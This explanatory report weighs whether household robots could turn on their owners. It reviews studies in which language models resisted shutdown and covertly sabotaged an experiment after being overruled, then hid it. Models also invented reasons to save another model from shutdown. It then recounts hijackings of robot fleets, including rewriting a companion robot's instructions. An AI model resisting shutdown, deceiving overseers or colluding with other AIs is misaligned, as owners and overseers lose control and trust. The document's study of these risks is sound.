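A robot vacuum drives to its charger when its battery runs low and later goes back to work, which looks like self-preservation. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall uses this example in an article covered in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*, and writes that nobody panics about it because the behaviour is simple and the designers built it in. The vacuum has no concept of its owner's wishes, so it cannot knowingly act against them. Adding a voice assistant changes little if the assistant can only start and stop the same cleaning routines.

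A language model that controls a robot can recognise from text alone that two instructions conflict, so a poor understanding of the physical world is a better reason to expect mistakes than to rule out rebellion. Observer's *Why Robots Observe, But Humans Still Decide* (2026) makes a case for not worrying about rebellion yet. It describes robot dogs that patrol data centres and report what they see, while people make all the decisions. It argues that language models have no grounded understanding of the physical world and that giving them more autonomy would be too risky. A robot that does housework, however, has to act without asking a person about every movement.

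Software agents have already met the first three conditions in simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory where the project lead had overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run it reasoned that people would restart the work if it resisted openly. When asked about it later, it wrote that it had put its own assessment above the project lead's explicit directives.

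Ten of the other models never interfered covertly, and the eleventh did so once in 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. The result shows that a model can have a conflicting aim, understand the conflict and make a plan, but the rate does not indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.

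Language models still have limited skill at controlling robots. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* reports on a group called RoboHarm, which connected three AI systems to a robot arm and gave each system five dangerous orders, 20 times each. One order was to stab whatever on the table was not bread, and the other object was a lifelike doll. Claude Fable 5.1 refused this every time, while GPT-6 Astra refused once. For the other four orders, Fable refused only once in 80 attempts. When the order was to push a screwdriver into a toaster, Fable completed 6 of 20 attempts and Astra 7, and the robot tried and failed in the rest.

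These robots were dangerous because they obeyed, which is the opposite of rebellion. The test is still relevant to the body condition, since a robot too clumsy to reach the toaster on orders would be just as clumsy when pursuing its own aim. Clumsiness will offer less protection as robots become more skilful. The third system, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct2, completed only 6 of its 100 attempts. It cannot answer in words, so the researchers could not tell whether it had refused an order or failed to carry it out. An investigator would have the same difficulty identifying rebellion in such a robot.

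Whether an owner can stop the robot depends more on its design than on its intelligence. If the robot has no separate safety controller to carry out a stop command, the owner has to rely on the AI to obey it. A capable humanoid could also keep a person away from the switch.

### The robot-dog demonstration

Palisade Research, a US nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, came closest to testing the claim on a real robot. For its February 2026 report, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the group gave a large language model control of a robot dog and told the model to patrol a room. The model received images from the robot's camera and sent back movement commands. The room had a big red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

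In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made the behaviour less frequent in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate. By a standard statistical estimate, the physical robot's 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 60%, while 52 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 62%. These ranges overlap, so the lower count on the physical robot does not show that a real body makes resistance less likely. Palisade's announcement also identifies the model only as an "LLM", which matters because the group's other experiments show that models differ greatly in how likely they are to resist.

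The demonstration counts as "shown in a laboratory" on the scale of evidence used for threat models. The researchers chose the task, connected the model to the robot dog and built the stop button so that the model could interfere with it. A button wired to a separate safety controller would have been a different test. Palisade reports that the model resisted being switched off during a patrol, which is very different from attacking the person pressing the button. Such resistance would still be worrying if someone's hand were caught in a moving joint and the robot had to be stopped.

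### The larger experiment with software

Before the demonstration, Palisade researchers ran a much larger series of tests without robots. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve simple maths problems. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model got round the shutdown mechanism and went on to answer further problems.

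Some AI models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of the field, gives rates for individual models. Without such an instruction, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much stronger wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

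The models were also consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where the developer sets standing rules that a model usually receives before the user's messages. Schlatter and colleagues had expected models to follow rules there more closely. The maker of a household robot would naturally put a rule such as "always let people switch you off" in the system prompt, so this is one of the paper's more useful findings for a threat model. The percentages are less useful because xAI and OpenAI have since released newer models.

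### Was it self-preservation?

Google DeepMind researchers had already examined an earlier version of the maths experiment in 2025. Their paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish its task. The company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions both to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When it failed to comply with the shutdown, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to complete the main task or save its progress.

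The researchers changed the instructions step by step and ran 1,000 trials of each version. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around the files.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
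| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and should also have resisted after finishing the problems. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials each.

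In many of its failures, Gemini may not have knowingly disobeyed. In the version with the advance warning, it considered in 89% of the failed trials whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. If it believed that the user wanted it to get round the shutdown, it misjudged the instruction. The DeepMind researchers therefore call the danger "accident risk". They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they allow that Gemini might have a mild preference for self-preservation that this experiment cannot measure.

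One of Palisade's researchers answered that the group had never attributed the resistance to a will to survive and also traced it largely to a drive to complete tasks. The two groups disagree about how much the improved wording proves. Palisade found that some models still resisted after being told to put shutdown first. Its researcher added that a long enough search will find wording that removes almost any single behaviour, but that this does not explain when the behaviour will return. DeepMind tried Palisade's instructions in its own version of the experiment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's.

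The two sets of results are compatible. DeepMind did not test Grok 4, which caused most of the trouble in Palisade's trials. The task explanation does not fully account for one finding. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, models resisted more often when Palisade told them they would never run again. They may have some preference for continuing to exist, or they may have taken the dramatic wording as another clue that they were in a puzzle. Marshall calls the cause of the remaining resistance an open question.

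Perfect compliance in 1,000 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a family that pressed stop on its robot once a day would see roughly one failure a year.

### Why the motive matters for prediction

Each explanation predicts resistance at a different moment. Suppose a humanoid is carrying laundry upstairs when its owner tells it to shut down. If a drive to finish tasks causes resistance, the risk lasts only until the robot has put the laundry down, and clear rules about which instruction comes first should help. A robot with a drive to survive could cooperate all day and then resist when the owner wants to reset, sell or replace it. Rules about interrupting chores would not help much with that.

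The motive also affects which tests are worth running. A maker worried that the robot will resist leaving a task unfinished should interrupt it at awkward points in its work. To look for a survival drive, the maker would have to threaten an idle robot with replacement, convincingly enough that the AI did not suspect a test. Lynch and colleagues make the related point that a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway.

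For a person standing next to the robot, the motive matters much less, because the arm exerts the same force whether or not the harm is deliberate. At that moment, the person needs a stop control that works independently of the AI.

### How serious is the prospect?

In theory, a future robot could rebel without having a survival instinct. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, because a robot that is switched off cannot finish its work. Thorstad discusses a formal version of this argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. As a simple example, suppose a robot's AI assigns a value of 1 to a finished kitchen and 0 to an unfinished one, and expects its owner to press stop with a probability of 20%. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 0.80. If interfering would cut the probability to 2%, its expected value is 0.98, so an AI that only maximises expected value will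 interfere.

Thornley's proof assumes, among other things, that the AI ranks its options only by their outcomes, not by whether it has tampered with the button. If training adds a penalty for tampering of more than 0.18 in this example, the AI does better by leaving the button alone. But if the task is worth 10 instead of 1, the penalty has to exceed 1.8. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can reliably train in a strong enough reluctance to tamper, and whether it will hold when a task seems very important.

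Thorstad is sceptical of the wider argument. He points out that an AI may have several goals, and that a concern for people's wishes can outweigh the usefulness of staying on, just as his dog drops what it finds on a walk when asked, though it would rather eat it. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but cautions against concluding too much from the maths experiment. It was a single study of a single task, and nobody was at risk of harm. One of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance, and DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance in the models it tested.

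Thorstad disputes the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which needs far more evidence than a claim about a minor injury. His objections still apply in part to household robots. The robot dog experiment extends the finding to a second kind of task, although the same group ran both experiments and neither involved physical harm. One model caused most of the trouble, but an owner may not know which model runs the robot and cannot prevent the maker from replacing it in an update.

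People who take the prospect seriously expect the problem to grow as models become more capable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom TRT World quotes, calls surviving "an important instrumental step" for many goals. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, says that more competent models also get better at achieving things in ways their developers did not intend. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* argues that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are less interruptible as a result. It describes models' ability to operate in the physical world as early but improving fast. It is also an appeal for donations, so Palisade has an interest in the warning, just as Google has an interest in a harmless explanation for Gemini's behaviour.

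There is also some evidence that AI models pursue aims beyond their assigned task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models had the chance to help other models avoid shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking another model's wrong answers as correct, to lift that model's score above the shutdown threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused instead. A household robot that checks another robot for faults would be in a comparable position, though nobody seems to have tested this with robots.

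The sceptics have the better case about devices now in homes, because most are vacuums that cannot meet the first three conditions. For future humanoids, their case depends on developers solving a training problem, and attempts so far have had mixed results. Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has made substantial progress against the blackmail its models attempted in earlier simulations, but other models still committed sabotage in the group's newer scenarios.

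### When the AI is on a server

In 2026, AI agents also acted outside their permitted scope on real computer systems, as well as in simulations. A cloud-controlled robot's AI runs on such systems, so it could exceed its permissions without moving the robot. If the same service controls a fleet, one failure could affect every robot in it. Pressing the stop button on one robot would halt that robot but leave the AI running and connected to the others.

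Switching off the servers may take much longer. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities could not lawfully cut an escaped AI system's electricity fast enough. The authorities would first have to find the hardware, and backup generators or batteries might keep it running. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A household does not need to find the data centre to protect itself from its own robot, provided the robot's stop works without the server.

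### What the evidence supports

"Robots could turn on their owners" covers several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| Version of the claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A present-day robot vacuum knowingly defies its owner | None, and no plausible way for it to happen |
| A robot run by a language model resists shutdown during a task | Shown in a laboratory, on one robot dog |
| It resists despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown | Shown in a laboratory, for robots only in simulation |
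| It resists because it values its own survival | Argued only; present tests cannot separate this from other causes |
| A household humanoid plans to injure its owner | Argued only |

The second row may describe a wrong decision if the AI was confused about which instruction came first. The third row comes closer to rebellion because the instruction was explicit, but the AI might still have taken the situation for a test. The nearest evidence for the last row comes from software agents. Lynch and colleagues mention earlier simulations in which models took harmful actions in scenarios involving murder, but those models had no body and the people were fictional.

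An analyst can leave rebellion out of the threat model for an ordinary vacuum. For a robot run by a language model, the analyst should list the threat as "continues its task after a stop command" and note whether the AI can influence the stop. That wording covers the behaviour Palisade observed without requiring anyone to decide what the AI wanted.

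## Takeover by outsiders through cloud accounts and wireless links

In the best-documented cases of outsiders taking over household robots, part of the system accepted a command or released data without checking whether the sender had a right to it. Attackers rarely have to break encryption or manipulate an AI. Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is connecting, from authorisation, which establishes what that person or device may do. A hotel that gives every guest a genuine key card but programs all the cards to open every room has authentication without authorisation.

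Most known cases result from one of three mistakes. The maker's cloud does not check who owns a robot, the maker's robots share keys or have permissions that extend to one another, or a robot accepts wireless commands from anyone nearby. An intruder can also log in with the owner's password, and the best-known attacks on families apparently began this way.

### Ecovacs: abuse through a vacuum's speaker

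In May 2024 an Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum owned by Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, began making noises like a bad radio signal. The app showed that a stranger was using the robot's camera and remote control. Swenson changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse through the speaker in front of his son. On the same day, someone used an X2 in Los Angeles to chase its owner's dog. A few days later, an Ecovacs robot in El Paso shouted slurs at night until its owner unplugged it. The Australian broadcaster ABC collected these accounts in October 2024. Nobody has published who the intruders were or how many robots they reached.

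Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which intruders try passwords stolen from other websites because many people reuse them. The company also required a PIN to view live video, but security researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked it, not the servers or the robot, so anyone using different software could bypass it. Ecovacs later said it had fixed the PIN check and announced a security update for X2 owners, due in November 2024.

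### Servers that did not check who owned the robot

Swenson's intruder probably needed his password, but a good password would not have protected owners of the Romo, a roughly $2,000 robot vacuum from the drone maker DJI.

Many robots exchange messages with the cloud through a broker, a server that sorts messages into separate channels for each robot. DJI's broker checked whether a customer's token was genuine but not whether the customer owned the robot, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. Anyone with a valid token for one Romo vacuum could read the messages of the others.

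In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. When his home-made app contacted DJI's servers, nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries responded, he told The Verge for *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Popular Science reports that he could get live video, microphone audio, and floor plans from the robots, and could estimate each one's location from its internet address. In a demonstration from another country, he entered the serial number of a journalist's Romo, saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and produced an accurate map of the home.

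DJI told Popular Science that it had found the fault in an internal review in late January and corrected it with updates on 8 and 10 February, which required no action from owners. According to The Verge, Azdoufal lost the camera and steering functions first, and by the next morning his program could not reach any robot, including his own. PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots* reports that DJI's spokesperson acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for strangers to watch live video. That understates the problem, since Azdoufal said he had tried out the live video with a friend. Other weaknesses were not fixed at first, including a way to view the video without the security PIN. DJI later paid him $30,000, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, but did not make clear which finding the reward was for.

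Later that year Azdoufal examined the small talking robots Eilik and Eiliko, which the Chinese company Energize Lab sells as desktop companions for around $140. The robots send their owners' speech to servers in Beijing, where a language model composes the replies. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that some of these servers required no login.

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an October investigation by The Verge. Azdoufal could reach 13 million conversations and what appeared to be every active Eiliko, about 68,000 robots. The company's software had used the conversations to build profiles of the owners, more than 31,000 of them children. One profile described a 52-year-old woman as isolated and slow to trust her family. The service also kept photographs of children and audio clips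 at web addresses that anyone could open.

A Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then changed the robot's memory and instructions over the internet, with the reporter's knowledge. The robot told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive orders. Some of the language model's safeguards kept working, and the robot still advised against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal said an attacker could have altered the whole fleet at once.

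A child who trusts the robot may believe what it says or do what it asks. A threat model that covers only movement would leave out this risk, and the robot would seem almost harmless because it has no dangerous motors. Owners might also not notice a takeover, because Azdoufal could replace the AI model and voice with others that sounded natural.

Cybernews counts about 8.3 million conversations instead of 13 million, and the reports do not explain the difference. It also counts 103,956 internet addresses for Eiliko households, well above the number of robots. This probably overstates the number of homes, because a household's address can change. The Verge spent more than a month writing to ten Energize Lab email addresses and contacting the company's staff on LinkedIn without getting a reply, according to *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026).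 No fix had been announced by mid-October.

### Keys that fit a whole fleet

Even when every robot has its own proof of identity, one robot's credentials can allow control of all the others. Shark's robot vacuums identified themselves to Amazon's cloud with a digital certificate, a file that works like an identity card. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), a researcher who calls himself tokay0 took one vacuum apart and found that its certificate also gave access to the messages of every other Shark device in the same Amazon region. An attacker would have needed physical access to one vacuum, but could have bought it in a shop.

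He tested the flaw on two vacuums of his own and gained full control of the second. On models with the right hardware, an intruder could have seen the live camera feed, the stored map and the home's Wi-Fi password in readable form. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region within 24 hours, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a test message. These figures suggest how many vacuums an attacker might have reached, not how many were actually taken over.

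The maker, SharkNinja, was slow to fix the flaw. Tokay0 reported it on 1 March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, and the company acknowledged his report that month. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* dates his public disclosure to 13 July, after the customary 90 days had passed without a fix. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, seven days after the disclosure. The company told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

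The repair took place in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install. However, any Wi-Fi password copied before 20 July would still work for anyone within range of the router until the owner changed it.

The Hookii Neomow, a robot mower, had a cruder version of the same weakness. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security company IOActive, reports that every mower in the fleet had identical login details. The maker's broker also still had its factory-set administrator password. The testers could list 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could have sent commands to any of them.

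### Robots that obey anyone nearby

A new robot needs the home's Wi-Fi password before it can reach the cloud, so many robots accept set-up messages from a nearby phone over Bluetooth. The robot should first check that the sender is authorised, for example by requiring them to press a button on its casing. Without such a check, a neighbour or someone in a parked car may be close enough to take control. In 2024, with the owner's consent, ABC journalists used a Bluetooth flaw to watch through the camera of an Ecovacs X2 from outside the building.

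The Chinese company Unitree, which makes robot dogs and the humanoid G1, has had several such problems. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes two from 2025. Strangers could locate the Go1 robot dog over the internet and watch its camera without logging in. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of the G1 and several other models. The robots shared built-in encryption keys and hardly checked who was connecting, so anyone within radio range could gain full administrator rights.

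Makris and Finisterre wrote that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. They said Unitree had shown no meaningful interest in their warnings. PC Gamer's *Horrible news* reported that after they went public, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon.

Less than a year later, the researcher Olivier Laflamme took control of the G1 EDU, the version for education and research, by a different route that he called UniBLEed. His disclosure of 27 August 2026 showed that the robot accepted the opening set-up message without Bluetooth pairing, and that Unitree's cloud gave out a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), these flaws and a programming error in the Wi-Fi set-up gave him control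 of the computer that runs the robot's movement. An intruder could also have used the robot's cameras and speakers.

Unitree added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published. His method no longer works as described, because an intruder now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that, according to Laflamme, Unitree released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though he had not tested it.

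Laflamme also said that UniBLEed could spread from robot to robot, but he tested this only on two G1s in one room. Further spread would depend on how many vulnerable robots are close together. If each infected robot has an average of *n* vulnerable neighbours within range and infects each with probability *p*, it infects R = n × p others on average. If R is below 1, a single infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infected robots in total.

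If one in 20 homes with a G1 has another G1 within Bluetooth range, and every attempt succeeds, then R is 0.05 and one infection leads to an average total of about 1.05 infected robots. In a laboratory with ten G1s, all ten could be infected, but the infection would spread no further unless someone moved a robot or the intruder found a way to spread it over the internet. For now, the maker's servers are a far more likely route than Bluetooth to a common-cause event in homes.

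Unitree has become easier for security researchers to work with. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026), Laflamme describes reporting flaws in the Go2 robot dog in October 2025 and getting a reply from the company's security team the next day. Unitree opened an official reporting programme that November and released a patch in February 2026. It will probably leave one of the flaws open in the educational version, whose buyers need deep access to program the robot. Unitree paid Laflamme $6,700 in rewards for UniBLEed.

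Wireless flaws can be physically dangerous even in robots without arms or legs. IOActive found that anyone who connected to the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot, over Bluetooth could switch off the suction that holds it to the glass. Without a safety rope, a 1 kg robot falling 10 m would gain about 98 J of energy, near the top of the range at which skulls broke in Gurdjian's tests.

### Demonstrations and attacks

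These cases differ greatly in what someone actually did to other people's robots.

| Robots | Reported reach | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs X2 and others | Not published | Strangers watched families, steered robots and shouted abuse |
| DJI Romo | Nearly 7,000 | A researcher received data from strangers' robots and tried the video with a friend |
| Shark vacuums | About 674,000 responded | A researcher controlled a second vacuum he had bought |
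| Energize Lab Eiliko | About 68,000 | A researcher searched strangers' conversations and altered a reporter's robot |
| Hookii Neomow | 267 | Testers listed the robots and confirmed that commands were possible |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Robots within Bluetooth range | A researcher took over robots in a test |

Only the Ecovacs case clearly reaches the highest level of evidence, "used against real households". In the other cases, the takeover itself counts as "shown on a product on sale". Owners in the DJI and Energize Lab cases still lost some privacy because Azdoufal, whatever his intentions, could see information about people who had never agreed to a test.

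Cybernews reports signs that hackers had already broken into one of Energize Lab's servers, which the company shared with two organisations in Pakistan. These signs do not establish that the hackers read conversations or changed any robot.

There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw before the fix, but this is only mildly reassuring. Without an ownership check on the server, an intruder quietly watching a camera looks much like a customer doing the same. The Ecovacs attackers became known because they shouted. An owner would not notice a silent intruder, and the intrusion could be found only in the maker's logs, if it kept any.

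### What a count of flaws can measure

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. report its first figures, which cover records up to 16 November:

- Of 1,134 records with an assessment, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby. Only 8 require touching the hardware.
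- Of the 255 records that concern robots specifically, 167 (65.5%) describe attacks over a network that need neither a login nor any action by the user.
- There is confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- The group judges that 81 of the robot records (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety.

The figures support putting network access near the top of a threat model and hidden connectors under the casing further down. They do not measure how likely an attack is, because a record describes a flaw whether it affects one laboratory machine or half a million vacuums, and whether or not anyone has used it. For example, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a critical flaw in the Go2 with the note "Not known to be exploited" and a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, which rates how bad the flaw is, not how often attackers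 use it.

The number of records also depends on where researchers look and what makers let them report. Unitree invites reports through its programme, which adds to its total. Hypershell, which makes a powered exoskeleton, told IOActive that it was not pursuing reports from outside researchers. A buyer who judged products only by the number of published flaws might prefer the company that turned researchers away. Kaspersky's *Vulnerabilities in a toy robot permitting snooping. Seriously* advises buyers to look at how the maker responded, since researchers can find flaws in any device.

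*Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which describes an earlier collection, points out that many flaws never enter the public lists. A company can repair a missing check on its server without telling anyone. Even when a flaw is listed without a confirmed fix, the maker may have fixed it without publishing any evidence.

Researchers from the security company VicOne organise the group's events, according to CTFtime, and VicOne helped build the database. In a press release before the launch, VicOne counted just over 20 public incidents and disclosures involving robots and similar AI systems in 18 months. The database has over 50 times as many records. Both counts could be correct, because they cover different periods and use different inclusion rules. VicOne sells robot security, so it benefits from a high count. However, the share of flaws that need no physical contact would matter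 even if the total were smaller.

To measure how often attacks happen, researchers would need the makers' server logs, reports from owners, and the number of robots in use. No maker seems to publish all three. Until makers do, any estimate of one household's chance of a takeover will be rough.

### IOActive's reviews of 2017 and 2026

The security firm IOActive has examined robots twice, nine years apart. In 2017, its researchers found nearly 50 flaws. They warned that intruders could use the humanoid robots Pepper and NAO to spy on owners or hurt people (Fortune, 2017). They also disabled safety features on a Universal Robots industrial arm that works beside people without a cage.

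| | 2017 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Over a dozen, for homes, businesses and factories | A mower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner |
| Flaws | Nearly 50 | 38, of which 16 critical |
| Who searched | Human specialists | An AI agent guided by people |
| Makers' response | Four of six replied | IOActive contacted all three; at least one declined reports |

In both reviews, robots accepted connections without a login and installed software without checking that it came from the maker. IOActive concludes that the types of flaw are the same and that makers have not significantly improved how they deal with researchers. The conclusion about flaws is well supported for the three products IOActive tested in 2026.

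The average rose from about four flaws per robot to almost 13, but this does not show that robots became three times less secure. IOActive did not test the same products again, and an AI agent may find more flaws in the same robot than a person would. Three products are also too small a sample of a market with dozens of makers.

DJI closed its most serious hole within days, and Unitree went from ignoring researchers' warnings to paying for them. The conduct of Hypershell and Energize Lab supports IOActive's gloomier view. Makers' treatment of researchers seems to vary more from company to company than it changed between 2017 and 2026. IOActive sells security assessments, and Alias Robotics, its partner in the newer review, specialises in robot security, so both would benefit if makers took the warning seriously.

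### How AI tools lower the skill needed

Azdoufal found the DJI flaw by using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with the cloud. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, argues that such tools make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. Azdoufal's case shows that someone with no apparent background in robot security can find a serious flaw while working on something else, but he is a software engineer, so it does not show what a complete beginner could do.

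In a large fleet, a small drop in the skill needed to inspect a robot's messages can make a flaw much more likely to be found. Suppose, for illustration, that one owner in 100,000 has both the ability and the wish to inspect them. Among 7,000 owners, the expected number of such people is 0.07, and the flaw will probably stay hidden. If an AI assistant raises the share to one in 1,000, the expected number is seven. Some of them may report the flaw, but one malicious owner would be enough for an attack, so a maker can no longer rely on flaws going unnoticed.

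The 2026 review by IOActive and Alias Robotics tested this more directly. The researchers gave an AI agent called CAI the name of each product and access to the robot, but no documentation or earlier research. The agent looked for ways in, tested them and assessed the damage. People guided it and stepped in when it reached the makers' cloud servers. IOActive writes that AI turns months of expert analysis into hours. Its article does not describe a human team working on the same robots without AI, so the time saved is an expert's estimate, not a measurement. The people guiding the agent were also specialists, who would recognise a failing approach sooner than most people.

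AI developers now test their own models' ability to find software flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reported on 2 December 2026 that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known logic bugs when given the program code without hints. A logic bug makes software do the wrong thing without crashing. Because the test covered only 21 bugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 74%. The models also found new flaws, including more than a hundred in one component of Linux, an operating system many robots use.

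A missing ownership check is a logic bug too. DJI's server was running as programmed, without crashing, when it sent a stranger someone else's floor plan. However, the models in Anthropic's test could read the code, which an outsider normally cannot do on a maker's server. The result is therefore better evidence of how AI could help a maker check its own cloud than of how it could help an intruder. An owner can often extract the software inside the robot or the phone app, so makers and intruders have more equal access to that code.

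### Who would take over a household robot, and why

An intruder who is after a particular person has to find out which robot belongs to that person, while other intruders can use whichever robots respond. Azdoufal needed the serial number of the journalist's Romo for his demonstration. Energize Lab made it easy to identify a person's robot by storing names, profiles and email addresses alongside the conversations.

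The harassers in the Ecovacs cases apparently wanted little more than a frightened reaction from the robots' owners. Those cases also involved voyeurism, if only briefly. Voyeurs have gone much further with ordinary cameras. In late 2025 South Korean police announced the arrest of four people suspected of breaking into about 120,000 internet-connected cameras, and said that some of them had sold sexual footage. A robot vacuum's camera is close to the floor, but the robot can carry it into a bedroom.

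Extortionists could lock a robot and demand money to release it. IOActive demonstrated this in 2018 on Pepper and NAO with malicious software that stopped them working and disabled the factory reset. Few families would pay much to unlock a $490 vacuum, but they might pay to keep a recording private. Fraudsters could also use what people confide to a talking robot. Azdoufal searched Energize Lab's database for the word "suicide" and found owners asking about death. A caller who learned that someone was lonely and distrusted their family could target that person with a scam tailored to them.

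Burglars could use a floor plan and a record of when the robot cleans an empty home, but there seems to be no documented case of this. An IP address gives only an approximate location, and a burglar can check whether anyone is home by ringing the doorbell. The threat is more plausible if the intruder already knows the home address. IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Can Use Your Robot to Cause You Harm*, an early article about home robots, mentions neighbours and stalkers as well as foreign hackers. A neighbour or stalker may be close enough to use Bluetooth.

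Builders of botnets, networks of hijacked devices, mainly want the robot's computer and internet connection. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. A robot vacuum in such a network might go on cleaning normally. Recorded Future warns of a "physical botnet" whose robots could also move on command. This would be much more dangerous, but it remains hypothetical apart from small demonstrations such as Laflamme's.

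States have the resources to attack well-protected systems, but most homes hold little of interest to them. The exceptions are the homes of officials, soldiers, journalists and dissidents, where a robot could record conversations or provide a way into a work computer on the same network. Recorded Future's main scenario for state espionage takes place in a munitions factory, and it offers less evidence for homes. A government with power over the maker might not need to break in, since it could demand the data that robots already send to the company.

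## Attacks through what the robot hears, sees or has learned

An outsider who cannot get into a maker's servers may still be able to steer a robot by talking to it, showing it something, or tampering with the examples its AI learns from. The robot's login checks can work perfectly while its AI acts on words or pictures the outsider chose.

These attacks count as compromise because an outsider intended the harm, but they resemble malfunctions because the weakness lies in the AI model. The remedy is also closer to that for a malfunction, since the maker has to change the model or the software around it rather than a password. An investigator who finds no suspicious logins and no faulty motors might conclude that the AI simply made a mistake.

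Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. A vacuum's "start" command has a fixed format, so the software can't mistake a photograph of the kitchen for one. A language model, by contrast, receives the maker's rules, the owner's request and the camera's view as a single input. It has learned from examples which parts to follow, and nothing verifies that an instruction came from someone authorized to give it.

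### Jailbreaks and the RoboPAIR study

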